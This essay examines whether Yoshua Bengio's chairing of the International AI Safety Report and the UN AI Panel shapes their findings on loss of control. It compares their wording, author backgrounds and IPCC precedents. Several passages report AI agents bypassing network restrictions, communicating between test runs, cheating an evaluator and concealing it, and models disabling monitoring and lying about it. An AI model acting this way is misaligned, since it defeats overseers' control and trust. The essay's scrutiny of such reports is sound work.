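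The separation faced a harder test in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September the Panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The brief reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, and presents their approaches as options without recommending any. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), mentions incident reporting and independent scrutiny. Twenty-two days later Bengio signed the letter asking for a registry of incidents and independent oversight. By Pielke's standard, he was right to make this request openly in a letter rather than slip it into the brief. But someone who reads both could easily take the brief as supporting evidence for the letter.

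### The case against him

A critic could set out the suspicion in four premises:

- Bengio holds a committed view about catastrophic risk.
- The chair can shape the text.
- That power moves the text towards his view.
- Readers cannot check whether it has.

Someone who accepts all four has reason to discount what the two bodies publish about loss of control, even if every contributor acted in good faith.

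### How committed he is

Bengio thinks the danger from AI is grave and wants governments to act forcefully, but he changed his mind in 2023 and again by January 2026. He said then that his new research had shifted his outlook "by a big margin" towards optimism, according to Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. He has also played down a danger. When the first full edition of the report appeared in January 2025, he told the Guardian that AI agents could not yet do the long-term planning needed to eliminate jobs on a large scale, according to *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, a copy of the Guardian article on the website e-mc2.gr.

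His optimism comes from his own research, however, which gives him a professional stake in the question. LawZero makes most sense if ordinary training methods produce dangerous systems and his alternative does not. Many scientists have a similar stake in the problem they work on. It doesn't stop them from changing their minds, but it can affect which evidence they find interesting. The critic's first premise therefore holds for Bengio's view of how serious the problem is, but less well for his view of how it will turn out.

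### What the chair can change

The UK government chose Bengio directly. Two months earlier, in September 2023, it had appointed him to the advisory board of its Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, so the officials who now provide part of the secretariat belong to an organisation he once advised. The 2026 edition names its writers and describes the review of their drafts, but its account of the process does not explain how the writers were chosen or what part Bengio played in choosing them. The UN Panel's members, by contrast, were recruited through an open call and elected him.

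The 2026 edition makes two statements about who controls its text, and they seem to conflict. Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team, led by the chair, "jointly had full discretion over its content". The disclaimer says the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the report and oversaw its development from beginning to end.

The two statements are compatible if discretion means that no government, company or reviewer could dictate a sentence, and responsibility means that the chair answers for the result. But neither statement settles what happens if the chair and a chapter lead disagree about a paragraph. The chair can reasonably insist on changes because he must answer for every sentence, but the chapter lead shares full discretion and can reasonably refuse. Bengio may never have overruled anyone, but his title would give him the stronger position in such a dispute.

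The notice on Bengio's website makes control over the report look more widely shared than it is. Bengio mentions over 100 contributing experts, then writes that "these independent experts" collectively had full discretion. According to the report itself, only the writing team and its chair had that discretion.

The chair probably has the most influence before drafting begins, when the scope is decided. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio writes that "we" narrowed the scope to emerging risks after extensive consultation. The change dropped bias, among other topics, but kept loss of control. Bengio had two advisers during the planning phase, from February to July 2025. One of them, Sören Mindermann, had been the scientific lead of the previous edition and a co-author of the 2024 *Science* paper. Four other co-authors of that paper (Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang)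 were senior advisers in 2026.

Even with the report's narrower scope, loss of control takes up eight of the 52 pages in the chapter on risks. It is the longest section in the chapter, but only by a page. The sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and human autonomy are seven pages each.

The UN Panel's text needs broad agreement. Ressa told the July briefing that a group of 40 scientists does not "drift toward the most alarming claim", because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". One co-chair would therefore find it hard to push through an extreme claim.

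Consensus constrains the wording more than the choice of topic, though. At the same briefing, Ressa said that members had discussed a thematic brief on children. The first one the Panel published was about loss of control, the subject most closely associated with Bengio. The Hugging Face break-in is enough to explain that choice, since it was the most striking AI incident of the summer and came to light after the preliminary report. A different co-chair might well have chosen the same topic. Even so, a chair can influence the choice of topic without changing the wording, and the text doesn't show how the topic was chosen.

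### Bengio's claims beside the two bodies' wording

Comparing Bengio's public statements with what the two bodies publish is the most direct way to test whether the chair's view gets into the text.

| Subject | Bengio in public | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Possible within a decade | Plausible to some experts, implausible to others | No estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss of control |
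| What systems already do | Worries that were recently theoretical now have evidence behind them | Early signs in laboratories, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control" | Agents pursued a goal nobody gave them, and broke into real systems |
| Conditions for losing control | A misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it | Sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling environment | The same three, all present in the Hugging Face incident |

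The 2026 edition makes much more cautious claims about extinction than its chair has. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider extinction plausible, citing six works, and that others consider it implausible, citing four. They say the sceptics argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio's 20 per cent estimate from 2023 does not appear in the summary or in the opening of the section on loss of control.

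The wording did not become more alarming between editions either. According to the Guardian article, the January 2025 report divided experts into those who thought loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely, and those who thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues contrast experts who consider it implausible with those who think it likely enough to merit attention, and no longer list a group who simply think it likely. That would be a strange result if Bengio had been pushing the text towards his own view.

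The 2026 edition is also careful about evidence. It reports that models have disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it, but adds that models that do this in laboratories typically fail in basic ways or get caught. It also reports that some models recognise when they are being tested, and that agents still lose track of long tasks. This section is closer to what Bengio said in his interview with Transformer than to his warnings about extinction.

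The third row of the table is a close match. That does not show that Bengio put the idea there, because other safety researchers use the same framework and the 2026 edition cites earlier work for parts of it. The meaning of "capability" also changed. In February, it meant the ability to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. In the September press release, Bengio uses it to mean the ability to pursue a misaligned goal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could do that, but people stopped them, so all three conditions were met only under the September definition, which is easier to satisfy.

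The two bodies also define loss of control differently. The International AI Safety Report defines it as a system operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN Panel defines it as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A system that ignored its operators for a week and was then shut down could meet the Panel's definition but not the report's. A politician who quoted the two bodies side by side could make it seem that a danger described as hypothetical in February had arrived by September.

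The Panel also used stronger language about safeguards. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that technical safeguards "are improving but still show significant limitations". In September, the Panel wrote in a press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Between those statements, over about two months, agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The Panel's sources included an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. New evidence may explain the whole change, but one company's incident, even with similar findings elsewhere, is a narrow basis for such a sweeping phrase.

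The press release gives the more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the Panel worries more about training. It thinks that the methods companies now use can produce agents that pursue aims nobody gave them and hide what they do. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's reasoning that greater competence helps a system that makes random mistakes but makes the problem worse when a system's actions consistently serve the wrong goal.

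The journalist Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, rejects this account. He writes that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server, and that frightened commentators uncritically accepted a story that suits companies eager to advertise the power of their products. LeCun takes a similar position. The disagreement is partly about words, since an agent could follow a logical path out of a poorly secured system because it had the wrong goal. Better tests could narrow the disagreement. The engineering explanation would be stronger if agents in well-built sandboxes with clear instructions stopped looking for ways around the restrictions, and the Panel's would be stronger if more capable agents looked harder.

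The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thus chose an interpretation closer to Bengio's than to LeCun's. Its press release names no expert who thinks the cybersecurity explanation is sufficient, though the Panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. But the Panel does not predict severe loss of control or give a date for it, so its published position is far milder than Bengio's warning about the next decade.

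A sceptic could accept some of the strongest claims. According to Rudaw, the Panel wrote in July that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, but hardly any complex software comes with such a guarantee. The emphasis matters more than the claim, because readers would draw a different lesson if it appeared in a list of routine engineering limitations.

The February report therefore gives the critic's third premise little support. The September brief supports it somewhat more, mainly in its framing. The comparison cannot separate the chair's influence from the effect of new evidence, or from the possibility that 39 other experts found the same interpretation convincing.

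### What readers can check

Readers can look up the works cited on each side, compare editions, and see the contributors' names and institutions. The UN Panel has published its brief as an advance unedited version and has committed to keeping earlier versions available as it revises the text, so readers will be able to follow the changes.

The discussions before publication are harder to see. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts and the replies to them. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report lists its reviewers, but not their comments or the writers' reasons for rejecting any. The public would not know if a dozen reviewers had objected that the section on loss of control was too long or too short, or who had proposed a change of scope. The critic's fourth premise is therefore wrong about the evidence but right about the decisions, which are the part that the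 chair is best placed to influence. Publishing the comments would be an easy way to answer the objection about decisions.

### Why the choice can still be defended

Eminent experts usually have views, and the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award all hold strong public positions on catastrophic risk. LeCun's is as firm as Bengio's, so if he replaced Bengio as chair, the report would be suspected of bias in the opposite direction.

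Review is also unusually wide. Besides the senior advisers, the government nominees, and the companies and civil society groups, the 2026 edition lists about 70 informal reviewers. They include David Autor, a labour economist, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement. People this different are likely to catch factual mistakes and one-sided citations. But reviewers who receive a finished outline mostly improve what is in it and are less likely to get a topic added or removed, so wide review does less to correct a tilt in emphasis.

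Bengio's standing may also attract contributors who would ignore an invitation from a civil servant. This is plausible, since well over a hundred experts have contributed to the series and most of them get little personal credit for it. Nobody can test it, because Bengio has chaired every edition. The same reputation could discourage people who think he has made up his mind, and the lists of contributors don't show who declined.

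Bengio's openness is a better defence, because anyone can find out what he thinks and read the reports with that in mind. An equally worried chair who kept quiet would have the same influence on the text but attract much less scrutiny.

### Watson, Pachauri and the IPCC

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist who became chair of the IPCC in 1997, spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. In February 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have him replaced. The next year, the US government declined to support Watson for a second term and backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. Member governments elected Pachauri in April 2002 by 76 votes to 49. Some developing countries had their own reason to support him, since no chair had yet come from the developing world.

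If the American government hoped for a milder IPCC, it did not get one. In 2001, under Watson, the IPCC judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007, under Pachauri, it raised this to "very likely" and called the warming itself unequivocal, because the evidence had grown stronger. Pachauri also became an outspoken campaigner.

This is some evidence that a chair's opinions don't drive an assessment's findings, though it applies only partly to AI. The IPCC chair does not direct the writing of the main reports. Each has its own co-chairs, and governments approve the summary line by line. Bengio is more involved in writing the International AI Safety Report than Watson was in the IPCC's reports. Watson's removal also shows that governments can use the power to replace a chair for political ends, especially when an industry with money at stake has influence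 over one of them.

In 2010, after errors in the 2007 report and complaints about Pachauri's outside interests, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. The reviewers noted that some IPCC leaders had been criticised for seeming to advocate particular policies in public, and warned that advocacy could only damage the organisation's credibility. They recommended guidelines on who may speak for the IPCC and how to stay within its reports and mandate. They also recommended that each chair serve for only one assessment, because two terms, about 12 years, was too long in such a fast-moving and contested field. The IPCC later made one term the norm, although Pachauri stayed until 2015.

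If Bengio had chaired the IPCC, the advice on public statements would have applied to much of what he now does. He partly meets it by announcing which role he is speaking in, but this works only if he keeps doing so and journalists include the caveat. A written rule would be firmer. It could require the chair to state in every open letter that he signs in a personal capacity, and to stay away from campaigns on a topic for some months before and after the body reports on it. Under a complete ban on advocacy, the series would probably lose its chair, and the public would lose an expert's opinion that it is entitled to hear.

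Chairs can also face complaints for sounding too calm. Soon after his election in 2023, the current IPCC chair, Jim Skea, told German journalists that warming of 1.5 °C would not end the world and that constant talk of extinction paralyses people. Like Bengio's warnings, his remark was a judgement about how to present the evidence.

### Ressa and Wooldridge

Ressa's record is another test of whether a chair's concerns appear in an assessment. She told the July briefing that she had spent her career on what happens to a society when its information "is poisoned". She then summarised what she considered the preliminary report's strongest directional claim, from its section on human rights and democracy: the most urgent change in governance is to stop policing individual posts and regulate the systems that spread manipulation. This is close both to her own cause and to a policy recommendation.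 She credited the section to other members of the Panel, so its agreement with her views may come from the evidence or from which experts chose to work on it. The same uncertainty applies to Bengio and loss of control.

She shares his alarm. According to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), she said at the launch that the risks to societies, security and the human species are already "too high". Like him, she sometimes says when she is not speaking as a co-chair, as she did at the briefing when she suggested that citizens could press governments that fail to act. The two co-chairs differ in profession, region and favourite subject, but both think that the world is moving too fast and doing too little. Pairing them keeps the Panel from being only about loss of control, but it does little to reassure people who are sceptical of the risks.

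Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, would reassure the sceptics more. He chairs the November 2026 report of AI100, a study of AI and its effects that Stanford University plans to continue for a hundred years, with a report about every five years. *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), his popular history of the field, treats the singularity, in which machines rapidly outgrow human intelligence and control, as implausible. But in February 2026 he told the Guardian that the commercial race to release poorly tested AI had created a real risk of a disaster like that of the airship Hindenburg, which could destroy public confidence in the technology.

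Differences between Wooldridge's report and Bengio's can't simply be attributed to their chairs, because the reports have different purposes. AI100 covers the whole field, including its benefits, history and place in society, whereas the International AI Safety Report covers emerging risks from general-purpose systems, so AI100 would naturally spend less of its space on catastrophe. A Stanford committee commissions AI100 with no mandate from governments, and its panels have been free to make recommendations. In 2016, under another chair, AI100's panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Ten years of progress in AI make that judgement a poor guide to the present, but it shows that AI100's calm tone predates Wooldridge.

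To isolate the chair's effect, an organization would have to give two teams the same question, deadline and literature, with Bengio leading one and Wooldridge the other. None has tried this, though a trial on a single section would take few resources.

### Rotation and paired chairs

Bengio has chaired all three main editions of the International AI Safety Report. Rotating the role would keep the series from being identified with one person and let readers see how much the text depends on him. If the section on loss of control read much the same under his successor, his critics would lose most of their argument. A new chair would have less experience, which matters in a project that has to produce a new edition in about a year. A limit of two or three full editions would be a reasonable compromise, and the report's move to a permanent home would be a good time to change chairs.

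Rotation does not ensure a neutral chair, however. Pachauri turned out to be as outspoken as Watson. Much depends on who chooses the successor, which at present would presumably be the host government. If it chose alone, other countries might suspect that it wanted a friendlier chair, as many did in 2002. An election by the Expert Advisory Panel from an open list of candidates would be harder to dismiss.

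Paired chairs could challenge each other's wording before publication, but they would have to disagree about the evidence. The General Assembly's rule for the UN Panel pairs a chair from a developed country with one from a developing country, which serves a different purpose. A pair like Bengio and Narayanan would do more for readers who distrust Bengio, because Narayanan has defended a detailed opposing account and, as a senior adviser to all three editions, knows how the series works.

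Such a pair could also deadlock, or settle on vague sentences that neither believes. They would need a rule to print both positions when they cannot agree, with the evidence for each, and to say what finding would settle the matter. Two chairs also cannot represent three camps. If they argued all year about extinction, the report might have even less space for discrimination or labour exploitation, so someone outside the pair would have to make sure it still covered those subjects.

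For the International AI Safety Report, pairing is a better remedy than rotation because it brings disagreement into the drafting, whereas rotation may only replace one committed chair with another. Rotation is more useful to the UN Panel. It already has two co-chairs, and its members could use the next election to choose a pair who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

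## The disciplines and institutions the authors come from

A chair also influences a report by choosing who writes it. The UK government's rules for the first International AI Safety Report gave Bengio the final decision on its scope, its wording and who joined the writing group. He also appointed the senior advisers, while officials in the secretariat handled recruitment and advised him. Under the rules, writers were to come "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise", but there was no minimum for any field. The rules covered only the 2024 and 2025 editions, so they are only a guide to how Bengio's team recruited the 2026 writers.

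According to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*, three UN bodies reviewed the applicants to the UN Panel, which includes experts from "all regions and disciplines". Bengio writes on his website that the contributors to the 2026 edition represent "diverse perspectives and disciplines". Readers can check both claims against the lists of names.

### Counting the authors

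The tables below classify each person once by field and once by employer. Field means the subject a person mainly works on, whatever their degree. The UN publishes a short biography of every Panel member, but the International AI Safety Report lists only employers, so the fields of its writers and advisers are a judgement based on the work they are best known for. Someone else classifying them might move three or four people in any column.

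An AI safety or governance institute is an organisation outside universities that mainly studies the risks, governance or future course of advanced AI. The table groups public research institutes, such as Inria in France and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, with universities. It counts Bengio only as a member of the UN Panel because he chairs the other report's writing team.

| Field | Writers 2024 | Writers 2025 | Writers 2026 | Senior advisers 2024 | Senior advisers 2025 | Senior advisers 2026 | UN Panel |
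|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 11 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 23 | 16 | 32 |
| Economics | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Law and policy | 4 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Philosophy and ethics | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other social science | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Medicine and natural science | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AI forecasting, or none of these | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
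| Total | 17 | 30 | 33 | 26 | 32 | 24 | 40 |

| Employer | Writers 2024 | Writers 2025 | Writers 2026 | Senior advisers 2024 | Senior advisers 2025 | Senior advisers 2026 | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University or public research institute | 11 | 20 | 18 | 21 | 26 | 21 | 29 |
| AI safety or governance institute | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other civil society | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
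| Company | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Government or intergovernmental body | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent or not stated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Some people were hard to classify by discipline. Tiancheng Hu, one of the 2026 writers, is a doctoral student in Computation, Cognition and Language. The University of Cambridge reports that he co-wrote the section on what current AI systems can do. He counts as a computer scientist here because that section is about testing software, though he could also be classed as a linguist or psychologist.

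Leslie Teo of the UN Panel was once chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and now leads the development of a large language model for Southeast Asia. He is counted here as a computer scientist because of his present work. His is the only UN biography that mentions economics, so this choice leaves the Panel with no economists.

Sorting writers by employer is imprecise. The 2025 edition lists Ben Garfinkel under the University of Oxford, and he is counted there, but he also directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute. The table therefore probably understates the role of such institutes. On the other hand, three of the ten institute writers in 2026 fit the label only loosely. Anson Ho works for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the technology, and Richard Moulange works for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which also studies biological threats. Raymond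 Douglas, of Telic Research, is best known for work on how people could gradually lose influence to AI. Leaving them out would reduce the number to seven.

### Fewer computer scientists, more people from risk institutes

Computer scientists made up nearly two thirds of the 2024 interim edition's writers, half of the 2025 team and less than a third of the 2026 team. Counting all four forecasters as computer scientists would raise the 2026 figure from ten to 14, still well under half the team.

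Specialists in law and policy are now the largest group, with 12 of the 33 writers. The team also includes philosophers, two people who work on biological risks, and a cognitive scientist, Cameron Jones. Bengio's claim about diverse disciplines is fairly accurate for the writers overall, but only two come from economics and none from sociology, anthropology or history.

The number of writers from institutes devoted to advanced-AI risk has grown from three to six to ten. Leaving out organisations that fit this description only loosely, it has still grown from two to four to seven. Those seven work for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research, SaferAI in France, the KIRA Center in Germany, Concordia AI in Beijing and Forethought, which has two writers. The other three each work for a different organisation that fits only loosely.

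None of the ten computer scientists on the 2026 team works at one of these institutes. The institute writers are mostly policy specialists and forecasters, along with a labour economist and a biosecurity researcher. This is partly because few university departments employ people to study how quickly AI might automate its own development, so anyone recruiting such a person for a report will probably look outside the universities. But the literature on some of these questions is small, and the people asked to assess it may be its authors or their colleagues.

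People who choose to work full time on a danger usually think it deserves attention, and this affects how much space they believe an assessment should give it. A writer from a risk institute may hold this view without expecting a catastrophe.

The senior advisers differ considerably from the writers. Two thirds are computer scientists, nearly all work at universities, and none of the 2025 or 2026 advisers is listed under a risk institute. They therefore have the technical eminence that people often attribute to the writers.

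The writers also work mostly at institutions in Europe and North America. Concordia AI is the only employer on the 2026 list of writers that is clearly based elsewhere, although the government nominees who comment on drafts come from every continent. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues wrote in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the UK-led project had accomplished a great deal quickly, but that its design had given it a narrow scope and a limited set of stakeholders.

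### Who stayed and who left

All 17 interim writers stayed for the 2025 edition, and 13 people joined them. Only four of the original 17 wrote for the 2026 edition: Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper, Vasilios Mavroudis and Kwan Yee Ng. Nine of the 13 who joined in 2025 also stayed, and the other 20 writers were new.

Eleven of the 17 people who left after 2025 were computer scientists, but only six of the 20 newcomers are. Six newcomers came from risk institutes, compared with two of those who left. The departures alone do not explain the shift, because Bengio's team could have replaced the computer scientists who left with others from the same field.

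Some of those who left still helped with the project. Daniel Privitera, the lead writer in 2024 and 2025, joined Mindermann in advising Bengio on the plan for the 2026 edition. Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South were informal reviewers. Some of the others may have left because writing a long report to a summit deadline is a lot of work alongside a research career.

All but one of the 24 senior advisers in 2026 had served the year before; the exception was the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Bengio, his advisers and the secretariat are therefore the people with long experience of the project. New writers bring new opinions, but they are in a weak position to tell a chair who has led every edition that the outline is wrong.

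### The UN Panel's 32 computer scientists

Although its mandate is wider, the UN Panel covers a narrower range of disciplines. Four fifths of its members are computer scientists. The UN biographies also list one philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh; one scholar of children's lives online, Sonia Livingstone; one specialist in AI governance, Andrei Neznamov; and one trained physician, Bilal Mateen. Three others work in physics or on the environment, and Maria Ressa is a journalist. Describing the Panel as covering "all disciplines" is therefore an exaggeration, especially as its first report had a section on the economy and the biographies list no economist.

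The Secretary-General chose the members for their globally recognised expertise in AI, according to IISD, a think tank that reports on UN negotiations. That standard favours people who build or study AI over experts in the areas it affects, such as an authority on labour markets who began studying AI last year.

Counting members by field also understates the Panel's breadth somewhat. Aleksandra Korolova is a computer scientist at Princeton who studies AI's effects on society, and several other members study how people use and understand AI. One of them, Mennatallah El-Assady of ETH Zurich, told UN News (2026) that the Panel was "not just focusing on AI as a mathematical or algorithmic field" and wanted people to stay central to decisions. Computer scientists like these can explain how a hiring program comes to reject more women, but they are less likely to know what a court would accept as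 proof of discrimination or why an employer bought the program.

The Panel is geographically diverse, but somewhat less so than its list of nationalities suggests. At least six members from developing countries hold posts in Europe or North America. Hoda Heidari, whose nationality the UN gives as Iranian, works at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded a research centre at home. These members may understand two research systems better than anyone who has worked in only one. But members who work in poorly funded laboratories can probably better describe how AI research looks from there.

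Seven members of the UN Panel work for companies, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The seventh is arguable, because Neznamov has posts at both a research institute and the Russian bank Sberbank. No edition of the International AI Safety Report lists a writer under a company. The UN Panel has nobody in the table's risk-institute row, though Bengio, who is counted under his university, is also co-president of LawZero. The two bodies therefore draw on different institutions outside the universities.

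### People who sit in both

Five people have been involved in both the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel. Ludermir, Schölkopf and Ravindran only commented on drafts of the report. Heidari helped write it but left before the 2026 edition, and none of that edition's 33 writers sits on the UN Panel.

On most subjects, then, the two bodies have different drafters. If both reached the same conclusion about jobs, for example, a reader could reasonably give the agreement some weight, because the two teams also had different mixtures of fields. Agreement on loss of control deserves less weight because Bengio leads both bodies.

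Two bodies with no members in common could also make the same mistake by relying on the same evidence, such as one company's account of an incident or one non-profit's tests. How much evidence they share varies by topic, and readers would have to compare the references on a given point to find out.

The two bodies also try not to cover the same ground. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed its scope partly to complement the UN Panel. This saves effort, but the dropped topics are left to the Panel and others, and if the Panel deals with them badly, readers won't be able to check its work against the 2026 edition.

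### What happened at the IPCC

Most complaints about who writes an assessment assume that the authors' disciplines influence its content. The IPCC is the best place to test this assumption, because researchers have studied its authors and references for years.

Bjurström and Polk (2011), in *Physical and economic bias in climate change research*, analysed the IPCC's third assessment, published in 2001. They found that the natural sciences dominated it, especially the earth sciences, and that economics dominated the social science it included. The fields were mostly separate, with little integration except between closely related ones. They concluded that the research community imposes a physical and economic bias, which the IPCC then carries into policy.

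Whether this is a bias of the IPCC depends on each field's share of the climate literature as a whole. In *A Topography of Climate Change Research*, Callaghan, Minx and Forster (2020) used machine learning to sort some 400,000 publications on climate change by topic, then compared each field's share of that literature with its share of the works the IPCC cites. Social science was under-represented in the third assessment, but by the fifth, published in 2013 and 2014, it was the most over-represented field, with a share of citations 1.32 times its share of the literature. Engineering and agricultural science were the most under-represented. Research on biochar, a charcoal-like material that stores carbon in soil, was more than three times as common in the literature as in the IPCC's citations.

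Callaghan and colleagues' database omits some small journals, many books and most reports from outside academic publishing, and those omissions may affect social science most. They also warn that citing fields in proportion to their output is not the ideal, since a panel is supposed to judge what is relevant. Even so, their result changes the remedy. If there is little social science on a subject, somebody has to fund the research, because replacing an assessment's authors will not create it.

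Corbera and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, traced the careers of the people who assessed ways to cut emissions for the IPCC's fifth assessment. American and British institutions had trained a dominant share of them, and a small number were far better connected through joint publications than the rest.

Hughes and Paterson (2017), in *Narrowing the climate field*, extended that work to find out what the well-connected authors had in common. From a team of 279 they identified a core of 44, made up of the 20 who did most to connect the co-author network and everyone with more than 15 publications cited in the report. Of the 44, 39 were men, 27 were Europeans and 17 were economists, the largest group from any discipline. Of the citations to the team's own work, 53 per cent went to 38 people. Another 71 authors had no research cited, including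 nearly half of those from the global South but only an eighth of those from the North.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, stood out. It runs large modelling exercises on energy and carbon. Only 19 of the 279 authors had ever worked there, but ten of them were in the core group of 44. More than a third of the whole team had either worked there or published with someone who had.

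Hughes and Paterson also found that authors wrote new papers to fill gaps the assessment had exposed, in time for it to cite them. The organisers encouraged this. One author, Detlef van Vuuren, had 73 publications cited, almost all published after the previous assessment. In the chapter on farming and forests, the whole writing team except the review editors published an article together. It makes sense for somebody to fill known gaps, but here the same people produced the evidence and judged it.

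This is good evidence that networks determine who has influence inside an assessment, but weaker evidence that they changed its conclusions. Hughes and Paterson infer that the report gave a limited picture of its field, but no second team of sociologists wrote the same chapters for comparison. Also, only 62 of the 275 people they approached answered their survey, and those who felt strongly may have been more likely to respond.

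Authors' nationality could matter as well as their discipline. In a working paper, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias what international organisations publish. They test this using government comments on the latest IPCC summary about cutting emissions. Governments do not comment on the UN Panel's text, so there is less room for this effect there than at the IPCC.

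The International AI Safety Report may have a core group like the IPCC's. Nearly three quarters of the fifth IPCC assessment's authors were new, but two thirds of its core of 44 had worked on earlier assessments. The AI report is much smaller and less than three years old, so its core, if it has one, would be the chair, the returning writers and a few institutes. The UK government's rules allow the report to cite work that no journal has reviewed, on the reasonable ground that the field moves too fast for journals. This gives the writers more discretion over what counts as good evidence, which can include reports by their own employers. The 2026 edition's references are public, so anyone could count how often it cites its own writers and their institutes, which would help show whether concern about a closed circle is justified.

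### Scope seems to matter more than discipline

The two AI assessments offer rough evidence against the idea that computer scientists push social questions out of a report and other scholars bring them in. Half of the writers in 2025 were computer scientists, and that edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. In 2026 less than a third were, and that edition no longer covered those topics. The UN Panel has 32 computer scientists and covers human rights and child safety.

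The simplest explanation is that an edition's scope determines its topics, which in turn determine whom to recruit. Emma Strubell, a computer scientist known for measuring the energy used to train language models, wrote for the 2025 edition, which had a section on the environment. The 2026 edition had no such section, and Strubell did not write for it. A critic who wants different subjects in the next edition would therefore do better to focus more on the planning stage than on the list of writers.

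An author's discipline may still affect how a report treats a topic once it is included. On jobs, a computer scientist might start from the tasks a model can now perform. An economist would also ask whether firms will reorganise, what customers will do if prices fall, and which new jobs will appear. The two could write very different paragraphs from the same evidence. Three editions and one UN report are too few to show how often this happens.

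### The case for technical authors

A report on the most advanced AI needs people who understand how it works. The UK government acknowledged this when it commissioned the series, promising Bengio the help of "leading AI academics" with the necessary range of expertise. A lawyer cannot easily tell whether a test of a model's hacking ability is sound, and misjudging the test would undermine every conclusion that relies on it.

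The argument is strong, and it applies to the present team more than its critics might expect. About half of the main text of the 2026 edition covers mainly technical subjects: what AI systems can do, cyberattacks, reliability, loss of control, safeguards, and models that anyone can download. Fewer than a third of the writers are computer scientists. These numbers suggest that the team has, if anything, slightly too few of them, though some of its policy specialists have technical training.

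The other half of the report includes sections on jobs, manipulation and human autonomy, which need economists, psychologists and sociologists. The team has two economists and one cognitive scientist, but 12 people in law and policy. Giving two or three of those 12 places to social scientists who do empirical research would broaden the team without removing any technical authors. The UN Panel has too few economists and lawyers, and could replace several of its computer scientists with them when its members' terms end in February 2029.

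### Whether outside review makes up for it

The people who read the drafts have a wider range of backgrounds than the people who write them. Among the senior advisers, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson bring knowledge that the 2026 writers have little or none of. But 16 of the 24 advisers are computer scientists, so as a group they strengthen the technical half of the report more than the social half.

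The outside organisations include some far removed from AI risk institutes, such as the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Ethics Centre in Australia. But five of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition also employed one of its writers: SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Alan Turing Institute and the Carnegie Endowment. Their comments may have been as tough as anyone's, but they are less of an outside check.

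Outside review is also a poor way to change how a section approaches its subject. An economist can correct a figure on jobs in a few hours, but rebuilding the section around a different question would take weeks.

Under the rules for the first report, if government nominees still objected to a near-final draft, the report could print their views in footnotes or an appendix. The interim edition has a page headed "Differing views", but the contents of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no such page. The rules gave this option only to government nominees, not to Acemoglu or Nelson. Extending it to the senior advisers would add a page or two and let readers see where a reviewer from another discipline had failed to persuade the writers.

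## Whether sceptics of catastrophic risk are represented

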